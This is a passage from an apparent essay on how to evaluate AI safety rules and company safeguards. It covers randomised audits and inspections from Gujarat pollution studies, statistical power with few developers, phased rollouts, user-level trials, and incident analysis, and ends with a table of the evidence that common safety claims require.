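Auditors can also be a source of error. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting plants chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system in a randomly chosen half of 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

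Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a pollution reading met the legal standard. The new system cut false reports by 80%, and the plants' actual pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. But auditors under the new system reported higher pollution than those under the old one, because they were more honest. Anyone judging the reform by the audit reports would have concluded that it made pollution worse. Illinois could check a random sample of its planned AI audits in the same way.

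*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) describes another experiment in Gujarat, which randomly assigned some plants to more frequent inspection. Inspectors visited these plants and cited them for violations more than twice as often as the others, but average emissions did not fall significantly. When inspectors choose which plants to visit, they tend to target the worst polluters, which a random draw often misses. A trial of random inspections may therefore underestimate the effect of ordinary, targeted ones.

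These studies covered hundreds of firms. Randomising the order of audits among nine AI developers would remove bias from regression to the mean, but the sample would still be small.

### Phased rollout and tests within a product

Randomizing products or countries instead of developers gives a larger sample. Suppose each of the four treated developers has six products, and the regulator requires three of them, chosen at random, to comply half a year before the rest. A change that affects all of a developer's products equally then cancels out. If the products' changes otherwise have a standard deviation of 8 points, the smallest detectable effect is about 9.6 points, compared with 17.5 for the study of nine developers. This design requires that a safeguard added to one product not automatically appear in the others, but it often will when they all use the same model.

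The phases also have to be far enough apart. Los Angeles County's 88 cities each decided when to make restaurant grades compulsory, but most of the large ones did so within the first year. Comparing cities by adoption date therefore adds little to comparing the county before and after 1998. Letting cities choose their own dates is also a problem, because a city worried about a recent outbreak might well have acted sooner.

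A company can get a far larger sample by randomly assigning users. Suppose 20 in every 10,000 conversations contain a harmful reply, and a new safeguard reduces this to 16. If conversations are independent, the company needs about 176,000 conversations in each group for 80% power, which a popular chatbot handles quickly.

Social media companies have run experiments of this kind, with mixed results:

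- Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, tested a message that asked Twitter users to reconsider an offensive post before publishing it. Users who got the message posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group.
- *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two trials, each with 100,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. Filters made offensive posts less visible, but people did not visit the site, read or post significantly more or less, and they wrote as much offensive content as before.
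- In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers had chatbots talk to people who had posted toxic comments. None of the six outcomes they measured, including later toxicity and suspensions, differed significantly from the control group's.

Without a control group, regression to the mean could easily have made the chatbots in the last experiment look effective.

Randomisation can also work within a single task. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) proposes inserting checks, such as having someone verify an AI agent's last step, at random points while the agent works, and estimating how each check affects the final result. A check's effect can depend on the situation, so the results would help companies decide which actions to check.

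All these designs miss some of what a company-wide commitment is supposed to do. A user-level test cannot measure better protection of model weights or a decision not to release a dangerous model, because both groups of users benefit equally. It also won't detect a change in an extremely rare catastrophe. To get from the effect of the safeguard to that of the rule, the evaluator also needs to know how many developers adopted the safeguard because of the rule:

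effect through the safeguard = share that adopted it because of the rule × effect of the safeguard

Suppose a randomised test finds that a safeguard lowers failure rates by 8 points. No developer used it before the rule, and afterwards three of the four treated developers adopt it, as does one of the five comparison developers. If the comparison developers show what the treated ones would have done without the rule, the rule raised adoption by 75% − 20% = 55 percentage points. Through this safeguard, it therefore lowered the treated developers' failure rates by an average of 0.55 × 8 = 4.4 points. The study of nine developers would probably have missed an effect of that size. The adoption estimate still relies on those nine companies, but company records can often show why a particular developer adopted a safeguard.

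### Evidence that does not rest on averages

With so few companies, an evaluator should also examine what happened inside each one. The most basic check is whether the developer adopted the practice that it promised or that the law required. If it was already testing every model for fraud two years before the rule, or still doesn't test them all, the new testing duty is unlikely to explain a fall in its failure rate.

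Adoption alone is weak evidence that a policy improved safety. Gujarat carried out its extra inspections, but pollution hardly changed. The Camden Coalition's hospital programme did no better than its control group, even though, according to J-PAL, it connected patients with outpatient care and medical equipment.

The evaluator therefore needs to find out whether the practice stopped the relevant failure. One way is to run the same model with and without the safeguard. Another is to go through individual incidents. Suppose a treated developer had 40 fraud incidents in the year before the rule, of which 24 used a method that its new safeguard is designed to block, and 21 in the year after:

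| Invented incidents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Method that the safeguard blocks | 24 | 6 |
| Other methods | 16 | 15 |

Incidents of the targeted kind fell by 75% and the others by 6%. If both kinds would have changed by the same proportion without the safeguard, it prevented about 73% of the incidents it was aimed at. A general fall in news coverage or in use of the chatbot would have reduced the counts in both rows. If fraudsters had switched to other methods, the count in the second row would have risen.

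Regression to the mean can still mislead here, since companies tend to build safeguards against whatever went wrong most often last year. Logs of blocked attempts help. If people tried the method as often as before and the safeguard stopped most attempts, a drop in incidents was not caused by people losing interest in the method.

Sidhu and colleagues list the records that investigators need: how users interacted with the system, what its agents did, which safeguards were in place, and who approved changes. They note that established high-risk industries routinely record near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Near misses happen more often than disasters, so counting them would give evaluators more data.

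### How much evidence should regulators demand?

Almost everyone in this debate favours basing policy on evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that two US administrations with sharply different views on regulation both told federal agencies to do so. People disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts and who should have to produce it.

Those who want a high standard of evidence argue that speculative rules impose real burdens for uncertain benefits, and that bad rules can be hard to remove. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado argued that new rules should wait until we know what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody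 can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate against, and that governments should not act on such guesses.

Their opponents reply that for some risks, conclusive evidence would arrive too late. The newsletter Transformer makes this point about catastrophes, which we hope never to observe, and quotes Newsom as saying that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". The existing evidence may also be skewed, because companies decide what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

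*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* offers a partial solution by separating two kinds of regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, which restrict what companies may build or sell. But it is a reason to adopt process rules, which require companies to do things like register models, assess risks and report incidents, because these rules produce more evidence. The essay lists 15 such measures. It answers the objection that they are burdensome by noting that leading developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding ones. It answers the worry that they will lead to stricter rules by arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

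This is a good argument for record-keeping, reporting and independent testing, but it doesn't justify every process rule. Paperwork takes time away from safety work, and a badly designed reporting duty can produce numbers that nobody can compare. A rule meant mainly to produce evidence should be judged by whether that evidence is usable.

Suppose someone thinks a rule is equally likely to lower failure rates by 5 points or to do nothing. By the power calculation, a study of nine developers would find no significant effect 87% of the time if the rule works and 95% of the time if it doesn't. After such a result, the probability that the rule works should fall only from 50% to about 48%. Requiring a significant effect from such a study before keeping a rule would therefore eliminate most rules that work moderately well. Supporters of a rule also can't cite such a weak study as proof that it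 works.

A plausible mechanism and a good test of the required safeguard are reasonable grounds for adopting a rule that imposes little burden and is easy to reverse. A burdensome or permanent restriction needs stronger evidence, unless the harm it might prevent is severe enough to justify acting on less. In either case, the legislature can write the evaluation into the law, with baseline tests, archived models and a date for reviewing the results. A government may have good reason to act before it knows whether a rule will work, but it should check the results before claiming that the rule worked.

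### What common claims need

Companies' claims about their own safeguards are often more specific than claims about laws, and easier to check. OpenAI, for example, reported that summaries of safety-relevant context improved safe responses by 52% in cases of possible harm to others, and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm, in its own tests of GPT-5.5 Instant. Percentages like these need a starting level, since an improvement of 52% could mean a rise from 10% to 15% or from 60% to 91%. They are also evidence about the safeguard, and a claim about a law or commitment would need more:

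| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| "We kept our commitment." | Dated records of the promised practice, checked by someone the company did not choose |
| "Our new model is safer than the old one." | Both models on the same unseen test, with the same judge, on several days |
| "This safeguard reduces harm." | A randomised test on enough users, with harm measured independently of the safeguard |
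| "Incidents fell because we signed." | Several years of incidents per conversation, unchanged reporting rules, comparison developers, and records of what the company changed |
| "The worst developers improved most." | A retest before the policy, or an estimate of how much regression to the mean to expect |
| "The law made developers safer." | Several baselines from before the proposal, a comparison group chosen in advance, placebo tests, a range of estimates, and evidence that the law changed what companies did |
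| "The law achieved nothing." | A confidence interval narrow enough to rule out a worthwhile effect |
| "More incident reports mean AI is more dangerous." | Figures for exposure, and either unchanged reporting rules or an estimate of how the share reported has changed |
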